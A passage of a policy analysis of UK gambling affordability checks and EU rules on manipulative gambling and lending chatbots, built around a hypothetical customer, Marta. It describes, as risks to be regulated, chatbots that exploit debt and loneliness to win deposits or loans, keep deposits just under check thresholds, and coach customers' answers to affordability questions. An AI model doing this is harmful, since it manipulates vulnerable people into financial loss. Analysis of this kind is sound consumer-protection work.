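| 8 | | £110 | £30 |
| 9 | £100 | | £130 |

Net deposits never exceed £150, so the operator doesn't have to run a check. If the account is empty at the end of the month, the customer has lost £130. At the 4.2% margin that Forrest and McHale found for casino-style games, a typical customer would have to stake about £3,100 to lose that much, and a lucky one could stake far more.

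The order of the transactions affects whether a check is triggered. A customer who deposited the whole £600 on the first day would trigger a check at once, even if they withdrew £470 a week later. Each operator counts only the deposits made with it, so a person with net deposits of £130 at each of five operators could lose £650 in a month without a check.

### What the credit records add

The deeper check, a financial risk assessment, uses data from credit reference agencies, which collect lenders' records of how people repay. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2025) describes a trial that began in September 2024 with some of the largest online operators. The operators sent the agencies details of accounts that had previously passed high-spending thresholds, and the agencies worked out what their records would have shown at the time.

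The second stage of the pilot involved about 1.7 million assessments of roughly 860,000 accounts. The agencies completed 97% of the assessments without anyone having to ask the customer for documents, compared with the 80% the government had expected. This figure shows that the agencies could usually find the right person, but not that their assessments were correct. Different agencies sometimes gave operators different results, and the operators didn't have enough information to understand why. Operators also took no action on the results, so the pilot can't show whether the assessments reduce harm.

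Two agencies compared the high spenders with similar people in the wider population. The high spenders were two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year. These multiples don't show how common such problems were. If 3% of the comparison group had defaulted, for example, the figure for high spenders would be between 6% and 15%, so most would not have defaulted.

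The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) announced on 7 July that the assessments would go ahead, with these thresholds for net deposits:

| Stage | Customers aged 25 or over | Customers under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

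The first stage covers only the largest operators, and fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed £5,000 in a day. The final thresholds would affect fewer than 3% of accounts. The Gambling Commission has not set the levels in between. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on 17 November that the commission had named the groups working on the assessments and would confirm the first stage's timetable at the end of the year.

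According to *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026), operators will receive an overall risk rating and information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and debt management plans. In the early stages, the commission won't punish operators for failing to act on an assessment, as long as they meet their existing obligations. This gives operators time to learn how to interpret the data but also weakens their incentive to help the customers the assessments flag.

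### The duty to watch and step in

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule also requires British operators to look for markers of harm, act on them and check whether the action worked. This broader duty applies from the moment a customer opens an account, however much they spend. Operators must monitor spending, time, betting behaviour, account activity, the use of tools such as deposit limits, and what customers tell them.

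The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples of worrying contact from customers, such as angry messages or requests for bonuses after losses. In one scenario, a customer uses a chat function to discuss how a bereavement is affecting their gambling. An operator therefore can't ignore such a message just because a chatbot received it.

An operator's response must match the risk. The operator might begin with information about spending, then phone the customer, require a spending limit and finally close the account, or it can go straight to a strong measure. Operators must not direct marketing or new bonuses at customers with strong indicators of harm, even if those customers have consented to marketing. This ban does not automatically cover non-monetary rewards, but under the guidance operators should continue them only if this doesn't increase the risk of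 harm. In Britain, tickets like those FanDuel's host offered Terry Thompson would fall under this weaker guidance.

After an intervention, the operator must look for a change in the customer's gambling and do more if the first step didn't work. DraftKings sent Joe Early nearly 300 responsible gaming messages. In Britain, it would have had to find out whether they affected his betting. The guidance also recommends spot checks of chat records and says the main measure of success is fewer signs of harm after an intervention.

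Gambling operators must intervene with a share of customers at least equal to the problem gambling rate for their products. The rule responds to operators' poor record of intervening. The University of Liverpool's *Does the Gambling White Paper bring major changes to protect vulnerable gamblers?* describes account data in which fewer than 1% of customers who lost more than £2,000 in a year had received a phone call about safer gambling. But the rule doesn't prescribe the outcome of an intervention, so an operator could meet the minimum by sending many mild messages.

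Operators must automate their response to strong indicators so that software can, for example, block deposits in the middle of the night. Customers can contest an automated decision that affects them. The rule requires staff to review how the automation worked in each customer's case, but under the guidance they need to do a full review only if the customer objects. These protections apply when software restricts someone's gambling, so a customer whom a chatbot persuades to bet more has no similar decision to contest.

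### Ceilings in Germany and the Netherlands

A British customer who exceeds one of these thresholds can usually keep depositing. According to Forrest and McHale, the German gambling treaty instead limits deposits for online sports betting to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. They also describe a Dutch plan for 2024 to require an affordability check when a customer deposited more than €700 in a month and to forbid deposits above 30% of income.

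A customer with a monthly income of €3,000 could deposit €900 under the Dutch plan, and one with €5,000 could deposit €1,500. The German limit is €1,000 for both, so the operator doesn't need to know anyone's income, but that amount can be far too much for a person on a low wage and a nuisance for a rich one. The Dutch plan adjusts the limit to each person's income but requires collecting more private information. In the United States, the proposed SAFE Bet Act also includes affordability checks.

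A firm limit is useful against a persuasive chatbot because it applies even if the persuasion succeeds. A chatbot could not get a German customer to deposit more than €1,000 a month with a licensed bookmaker, but it could still persuade someone who normally deposits €50 to deposit the full €1,000.

*Limit-setting in online gambling*, a review of the law in 30 European countries, distinguishes limits that cover a whole market from those that apply to one operator. A Swedish study, *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*, suggests why the distinction matters. It surveyed heavy online gamblers after the government made operators impose a weekly deposit limit. Many went on to gamble with other operators, and people at risk were especially likely to gamble at other online casinos. But many customers said the limit had helped them, and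 few reported negative effects. The results rely on what people remembered and chose to report.

### Before a loan, after a loss

Before they lend, British lenders must consider whether the customer can repay on time without borrowing more, missing other bills or suffering serious financial harm. Under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises consumer lending, it isn't enough for the lender to expect its money back. EU law has its own creditworthiness rules.

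Suppose a borrower has £200 left each month after essential bills and applies for a loan with monthly repayments of £260. The lender can compare the two figures and refuse the loan before the borrower owes anything. A gambling operator can't make the same comparison, because nobody knows in advance how much the customer will lose. The customer might make a series of £40 deposits, and the operator checks affordability only after the total has passed a threshold.

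Credit records add a further delay, because a person can gamble away their savings for a year while paying every bill, and their record will show no problem until the savings run out. Even the final thresholds for risk assessments allow large losses. Someone aged 30 could have net deposits of £2,900 over 90 days, or about £970 a month, without triggering one. That is roughly 40% of the median household's disposable income in Forrest and McHale's data. The light check would apply much earlier, but it would find only problems on the public record.

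Lenders and gambling operators also have different incentives to check affordability. A lender loses money if a borrower can't repay, so the check partly protects the lender. A gambling operator has already been paid when a customer loses a bet, so it doesn't bear the loss if the customer then can't pay the rent.

Lenders can sometimes detect heavy gambling that a single operator would miss because it is spread across several. They can do this before lending money that might pay for more gambling. Salad Money, a British lender, examines about 1,800 bank transactions for each applicant. According to its *Irresponsible lenders fuelling jump in harmful gambling*, it rejected 58,555 of 177,089 applicants in the first quarter of 2024 because of excessive gambling. That was 33%, up from 25% two years earlier. The applicants were mainly public sector workers with weaker credit histories, and Salad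 decides what counts as excessive, so the figures are a poor guide to gambling in the general population.

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required lenders to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. It covers how lenders sell and communicate as well as their decisions to lend. If a lender's chatbot kept suggesting new loans to a customer who said repayments were leaving them short of food, the FCA could object even if everything the chatbot said was true and the customer passed the credit assessment. The customer could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms, but could not sue for a breach of the duty alone.

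Gambling operators are not subject to the Consumer Duty, and the High Court rejected a general duty of care in the Betfair case. Operators' duty to intervene has a similar aim, but it depends more on the operator finding markers of harm. A rule against foreseeable harm could apply to a sales script before it harmed anyone.

### Who gets checked, and who doesn't

Privacy is one reason to keep the thresholds high. A risk assessment shows a betting company whether a customer has missed payments, which many people would not want it to know. Rhodes says operators will have to use the data only for regulatory purposes. An inspector would have to make sure that the results never reached the marketing team. Even a clean result could be misused, because a model might treat a heavy spender with no debts as a good target for more bonuses.

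The industry also fears that checks will drive customers to illegal sites. Mishcon de Reya's *Financial risk assessments in a changed world* (2026) argued for a pause because operators were already dealing with higher taxes, more regulation and a growing illegal market. Rhodes answers that operators' existing requests for bank statements put customers off, and that assessments using credit records would reduce the need for those requests. Neither prediction has been properly tested, because operators have not yet acted on any assessment. The effect will probably depend on how they respond, since a customer whose account is suddenly blocked may look for another site, while one who gets fewer bonuses has little reason to leave.

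Inconsistent data could make this worse. Evans (2026), in *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale', industry reacts*, covers the industry's objections to the July decision. The Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot* reports concerns that many more people could have to provide personal information. Rhodes says agencies mostly differ because one of them has missed a problem or not yet recorded it. If so, inconsistency would cause more missed cases than false alarms. She also says operators should not routinely ask for documents to confirm a result.

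False alarms are a bigger concern at £150. Kasra Ghaharian and two colleagues analysed bank data from more than 243,000 British gamblers. According to UNLV, their university, nearly a quarter would have triggered a check, and that group accounted for about 92% of gambling spending. Operators checked only 7% of accounts in 2024, but those checks used a £500 threshold and the figure covers only three months. Spears (2026) reports in *A quarter would trigger the UK’s gambling financial risk check, study finds* that about half of those over the threshold seemed to gamble in proportion to their income, though the article also promotes a casino site. A check that takes minutes and finds nothing does these people little harm, but an operator can harm them by overreacting to a weak sign. Webster and Sutcliffe remind companies, for example, that a single court judgment may concern a small or disputed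 bill.

Others think the thresholds are too high. Jason Heffron, who works on gambling harm at the charity Money and Mental Health, points to guidelines that recommend spending no more than 1% of household income on gambling. He calculates that this would be about £29 a month on an average British salary. The light check begins at £150 a month, about five times that amount. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* found that spending levels between A$380 and A$615 a year best separated people with gambling-related harm from those without. These levels separated the groups only moderately well, so many people who spend more will not be harmed, but £150 a month is clearly not safe for everyone.

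A lower threshold would identify more of the people being harmed, but it would also affect many more people who aren't being harmed. Since most gambling problems don't appear in bankruptcy records, low thresholds might be better used to show customers their total losses and invite them to set a limit. Operators could do this without checking anyone's credit record.

### A chatbot below the threshold

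Suppose a betting chatbot persuades a customer to raise their net deposits from £20 to £149 every 30 days. Over a year, the customer would deposit about £1,800 instead of £240 without triggering a check. The chatbot wouldn't need to know about the threshold to do this. But if it could see the customer's net deposits, a company could instruct it to stop offering bonuses when they reached £145 and start again when an old deposit dropped out of the 30-day count.

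This might be illegal, because operators must watch for harm below £150 too. An operator that noticed a sevenfold rise in deposits would have to consider whether something was wrong. But it may be reluctant to treat its own chatbot's success as a sign of harm.

The gap is wider for people who have already passed the light check. Until the risk assessments begin, these two schemes require no further financial check for up to a year, however much the chatbot persuades the customer to deposit. During that time, the customer's main protection is the operator's willingness to recognise other signs of harm.

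Coaching is less of a threat to the two gambling checks themselves, because a chatbot can't remove a court judgment or a missed payment from someone's record. It matters more when a company asks the customer questions. A gambling operator may ask whether a customer feels in control or where their money comes from, and a lender may ask about rent and childcare. A chatbot could usefully help an applicant understand the form, but it could also suggest a lower figure for living costs, which could lead the lender to approve a loan that it would otherwise have refused and that the applicant can't repay.

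An operator's chatbot could coach customers without telling them to lie, for example by asking, "You're still comfortable with your spending, right? Then we can get you back to your game." The customer has an obvious reason to say yes, and the operator gets a record of having intervened. The duty to evaluate offers some protection, because the operator is supposed to look at what happens to the customer's gambling as well as the answer. Lenders can likewise compare what applicants say with their bank transactions.

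Neither practice appears in Rhodes's or Webster and Sutcliffe's 2026 updates on the checks, or in the public evidence about DraftKings, FanDuel and Cleo. This is weak evidence that they don't happen, since none of those sources was intended to detect them and companies rarely publish their chat logs. The closest documented behaviour is in the March 2026 investigation, where general-purpose chatbots recommended casinos that skip identity checks. That helps people avoid a check altogether, rather than pass one or stay below its threshold.

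The Gambling Commission could search operators' account data for signs that chatbots steer customers below the £150 threshold. If unusually many customers with access to a chatbot had net deposits of £140 to £150, and similar customers without access did not, the chatbot would be a likely cause. The comparison is needed because some people will stay under £150 on their own to avoid a check. To test for coaching, investigators could pose as customers who admit that they can't afford their losses and then ask the chatbot how to answer the operator's questions.

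## European Union rules on manipulation, chatbots and consumer credit

British affordability checks examine a customer's finances but don't cover what a company said to get a deposit or sell a loan. Several European Union laws do cover this persuasion, and two recent ones govern how people borrow. An invented case helps show what each law would add.

In a hypothetical case, Marta tells an online casino's chatbot that she is behind on three loans and has had nobody to talk to since her partner left. The chatbot replies that it is always there for her and suggests that one more €50 deposit could win back what she lost this week. In a second version, she tells a lender's chatbot the same things, and it suggests that a €300 loan would relieve her stress. Both chatbots introduce themselves as AI and tell her nothing plainly false, and she accepts each suggestion.

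| Law | Applies from | Casino's chatbot | Lender's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, duty to disclose AI | August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, dark-pattern rule | February 2024 | Usually not | Usually not |
| Directive on distance contracts for financial services | June 2026 | No | Partly |
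| Consumer Credit Directive | November 2026 | No | Yes |
| Digital Fairness Act | Only a proposal | Yes, as drafted | Yes, with exceptions |

### Two bans in the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, and two of the bans concern persuasion. Under the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that:

1. the AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
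2. the aim or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. the person therefore took a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers exploiting a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. Here too, the aim or effect must be to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This ban does not include the third step, but a regulator would still need some evidence that the system could change what people do.

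Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), Marta's lawyers would need to rely on different bans for her debts and her loneliness. Over-indebtedness, even if temporary, can count as a specific economic situation under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it, but a company that uses AI to exploit it may still break the ban on manipulation. The guidelines don't bind courts, which may interpret the bans differently.

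The guidelines give an example similar to the lender's chatbot, in which a predictive model targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. Like DraftKings' bonus model, it targets people without talking to them. The lender's chatbot doesn't need to infer Marta's finances from her postcode because she has told it about her debts, which makes it harder for the lender to claim that the offer was a coincidence.

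The technique may be the hardest element to prove under the manipulation ban. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the guidelines require a distortion that goes beyond "lawful persuasion". The law firm Arthur Cox gives personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences as an example of a lawful technique, and imagery that people can't consciously perceive as an example of manipulation. Marta's case falls between the two. The casino could argue that she saw the suggestion, knew who was making it and could have logged off. A regulator could answer that the chatbot offered a lonely person companionship to get a deposit, and that she couldn't see its instructions.

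The word "purposefully" does not necessarily excuse the casino if nobody planned this. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it. According to the AI Act's introductory text, the company also need not have meant to cause harm.

Significant harm can be financial or psychological. Arthur Cox lists the factors as severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the person's vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone. Losing €50 is hardly significant on its own, but if similar prompts lead Marta to deposit €50 three times a week, she will deposit €7,800 in a year. Whether the lender causes significant harm depends more on the price of the loan and what happens to her other debts.

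A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a casino group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €140 million. But the Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented. A casino with customers in ten countries may deal with ten sets of authorities.

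### Telling people they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that develop conversational AI to design it so that people learn by the first exchange that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The duty began on 2 August 2026. It applies whether or not the system is "high-risk", according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Act gives this label to uses that carry heavier duties, such as assessing whether a person can repay a loan.

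An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. The law firm Ropes & Gray says it left Article 50 largely unchanged. The delay affects the model that determines whether Marta gets her €300, but the chatbot that persuades her to ask for it probably isn't high-risk. Goodwin (2025) noted that chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the AI Act in most cases.

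Both of Marta's chatbots comply with Article 50 because they said they were AI. The article doesn't require the company to disclose what it wants the chatbot to achieve.

Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition. The AI Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A voice bot that detected distress in Marta's tone would probably fall under the rule, but a chatbot that inferred it from her typed words would not.

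### Average and vulnerable consumers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers almost everything a business does to sell to consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care one can reasonably expect from an honest trader ("professional diligence") and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. The average consumer here means someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

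Some practices are likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, a court applies a different standard and considers how the practice would affect an average member of that group.

Marta doesn't fit either standard well. A circumspect consumer might see through a casino's offer of friendship, and neither debt nor loneliness appears on the list of vulnerabilities. Someone with a gambling disorder might count as having a mental infirmity, but Marta has mentioned only debts.

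In its 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice took a somewhat less idealised view of the average consumer, accepting that cognitive biases could impair such a person's decisions. The case concerned an Italian lender that offered customers insurance alongside personal loans. The court held that offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive or unfair.

Marta probably has a better claim under the directive's ban on aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't. A court must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Marta's three overdue loans and separation could well qualify.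 The directive doesn't require proof of significant harm.

The casino would probably deny undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. It could argue that a friendly chatbot has no power over a customer who can close the window. A lender that Marta already owed money would find that harder to argue.

### A dark-pattern rule that leaves most sellers out

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act targets dark patterns more directly. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

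An online platform is a service that stores other people's content and shows it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A casino offering its own games, or a lender offering its own loans, usually isn't one. Article 25 also doesn't cover small platforms or any practice that falls under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the gap as deliberate. Because of this gap, Marta would have to rely on older, more general consumer law.

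### Asking for a human before borrowing

Two newer directives add protection in the lender's version. EU countries must write directives into national law, so Marta's exact rights would depend on where she lives and whether her country had done this on time. France, for example, adopted its new consumer credit rules by ordinance in September 2025.

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, and EU countries had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, customers have a right to reach a human before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. But they have to ask, and they may not want to interrupt a sympathetic conversation. The right may not apply to ordinary consumer loans, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rules on explaining a financial product, and where another EU law has such rules, they apply instead.

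Directive 2023/2673 also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate customers. Countries must adopt measures against at least one of three practices: making some choices more prominent, repeatedly asking for a decision the customer has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. Repeated requests are the most relevant to a chatbot, but a country could choose one of the other practices instead.

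The casino's version falls outside this directive, which works by amending the Consumer Rights Directive. That law excludes gambling contracts.

### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Directive 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, has applied since 20 November 2026. Unlike its predecessor, it covers loans of less than €200, so it includes many of the small, short-term loans that an app can sell in a chat.

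Before lending, a company must assess whether the customer can repay, and it must do this in the customer's interest as well as its own. The assessment must use relevant information about income, spending and other finances, and may not draw on social media. The company may lend only if the customer is likely to repay.

What Marta told the chatbot could therefore help her later. If she said she was behind on three loans and the lending model approved her anyway, the transcript would be strong evidence of a poor assessment. A lender could avoid creating this evidence by keeping the chatbot and the lending model separate, but it would then have to explain why it ignored something its customer had told it.

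When an assessment relies on automated processing of personal data, the customer can ask for a human to explain it, hear their point of view and review the decision. This right is most useful to people the lender has turned down. Marta got the loan she asked for, so she has little reason to request a review. A review would also cover the credit decision rather than the conversation that led to it.

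Two other rules address the persuasion more directly. Companies may not grant credit that nobody requested, but Marta did request the loan after the chatbot suggested it. The directive also bans advertising that encourages people to borrow by suggesting that credit would improve their financial situation. Telling Marta that €300 would take the weight off her shoulders sounds very much like such a suggestion, but the lender would probably reply that an answer to one person in a private chat isn't advertising.

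Marta would also have 14 days to withdraw from the loan if she repaid the €300 and the interest accrued, whereas a gambler cannot withdraw from a bet after losing it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for digital markets. The explanatory text in the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the old directive as a general safety net, conceived before today's data-driven markets and personalisation. As a regulation, the new law would apply directly in all 27 EU countries. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The law would apply 12 months after coming into force, so probably not before 2028.

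The proposal would make it easier to count Marta as vulnerable, because it refers to any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, as well as to age, disability and credulity. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. They also point out that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. A chatbot that kept Marta playing with money already in her account could therefore break the law even if she made no new deposit.

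Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, including casinos and lenders. Ten dark patterns would be illegal in all circumstances. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), which summarises press reports on a leaked draft, these include repeatedly asking people to change a decision and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. If Marta turned down the deposit and the chatbot kept asking, a regulator might not need to prove that this affected her.

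Her original conversation contains only one request, so it would fall under the general ban. A company might argue that the interface is the chat window and that Article 10 doesn't cover the sentences inside it. This argument seems weak when software writes the sentences, but legislators could remove the doubt by mentioning generated replies.

Fernandes and Palumbo (*From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026) note that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. The leaked draft described AI that simulates a personal relationship to keep people engaged, and gave users the right to turn this off. Marta could use that right to turn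 off the chatbot's simulated friendship, but she might not want to because she lacks company.

The KIDS Act has a stronger rule, but only for minors. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would cover general chatbots as well as companions. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time, a problem that applies equally to adults like Marta.

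### Personalised offers and paid agents

The Digital Fairness Act's rules on personalisation are narrow. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data, such as health data. A gambling disorder might count as health data, but debt and loneliness would not.

The impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but this was left out of Article 12, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The European Commission had already criticised targeting that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including financial problems and negative mental states, in an earlier review (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

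Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. It might apply if a company used Marta's profile to charge her €15 for something that costs other customers €5, but not if the chatbot persuaded her to pay a standard €5 fee. Companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which is good for privacy but gives them a reason not to check.

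Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to approve every contract, only some or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose the conflict and get the user's approval each time.

Suppose Marta let an independent AI agent place bets for her, and a casino paid the agent's maker for each bet. On this reading, the agent could no longer bet for her without asking. The rule would not cover an agent that arranged loans, because Article 26 excludes financial services. It probably would not cover a chatbot like FanDuel's AceAI either, if its maker offered it in Europe, because customers submit the bets themselves.

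### Industry and consumer groups disagree

Before the proposal, technology companies argued that the EU didn't need such a law. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade group, said it would "merely duplicate existing regulations", because current laws already address manipulative design and addictive features. The law firm A&L Goodbody made a similar point about dark patterns. According to press reports summarised by Eastmoney, Germany's government wanted to amend the existing directives instead.

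Marta's case gives this view some support, since the current ban on aggressive practices might already cover what happened to her. But a regulator would first have to argue over issues such as the nature of undue influence and the viewpoint of the average consumer. A list of banned designs would avoid some of those arguments.

Game companies have a more direct financial interest. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Steininger (2026) reported a huge outcry in the industry because the proposal would heavily regulate free-to-play games. The leaked draft included price displays for virtual currencies and a ban on paid loot boxes and pay-to-win mechanics for minors.

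Consumer groups wanted more, and BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, asked for fairness by design and by default and for a definition of the average consumer that recognises that anyone can be vulnerable online. An academic proposal from DSA Observatory (2026) would treat the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence. This would suit Marta's case well, because a breach would depend on what the company exploited rather than which group she belongs to.

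In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects mainly to the off switch for attention-maximising features. She compares it to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through one setting after another. The European Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting businesses and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in to such features.

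The European Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the new rules would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of wasted time. Eastmoney reports an estimated cost to businesses of €678 million a year. The ratio of benefits to costs is about 20 to 1, but this is weaker support for the rules than it appears because the benefit estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to wasted time.

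### Gambling licences stay national

The EU has no common gambling licence, and the Digital Fairness Act would not create one. Each country decides which games to allow, who may offer them and what protections customers get. Two people in Marta's position in different countries could therefore have the same rights against manipulation under the AI Act but different deposit limits and self-exclusion schemes.

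National regulators could act on chatbots sooner than the EU. For example, a licence condition could forbid operators from making any offer after a customer mentions debt and require them to keep transcripts for inspection. The condition would bind only operators licensed in that country.

### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public case of an EU authority penalising a gambling or lending chatbot for manipulating customers. The nearest cases concern other products or other failings. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that a short-video platform's addictive design, including endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations, breached the Digital Services Act.

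Italian authorities have used older laws to act against chatbot companies. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million over its legal basis for using personal data and its lack of age checks. The same year, the Italian competition authority opened an investigation into DeepSeek under unfair-practices law because it suspected that the company didn't adequately warn users that its chatbot could make things up. Neither case concerned whether a chatbot had persuaded someone to spend money.

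### What a regulator would have to prove

The facts of Marta's case are given, but a real regulator would first need the transcript. The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and most sales chatbots are not high-risk. Under the GDPR, Marta could request her own conversations, as RTM did with his data in the Sky Betting case, but the company may already have deleted them. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have helped people claiming compensation for harm from AI to get evidence and prove causation in some cases, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

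Another difficulty is that Marta's misfortune counts under the ban on aggressive practices only if the trader was aware of it, and perhaps no employee ever read her message. A court could reasonably decide that a company knows what customers tell the software it chose to handle the conversation. If it decided otherwise, companies could avoid responsibility by automating their sales staff.

Causation is harder to establish for one person than for a group. Suppose 30% of customers in debt make another deposit when the chatbot doesn't mention friendship, and 36% do when it offers companionship. The offer clearly changes behaviour across the group, but about 30 of every 36 customers who deposit after hearing it would have done so anyway, so the chance that it caused Marta's deposit is about one in six. The general test in consumer law is easier to meet, because a regulator only has to show that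 a practice is likely to distort decisions.

Because an LLM generates different replies for each customer, a regulator who posed as Marta might never see the reply she got. If the chatbot encourages a deposit in only one of every 500 such conversations, a regulator who ran 100 test conversations would have an 18% chance of seeing an example (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,500 conversations, so the regulator would need software to run them.
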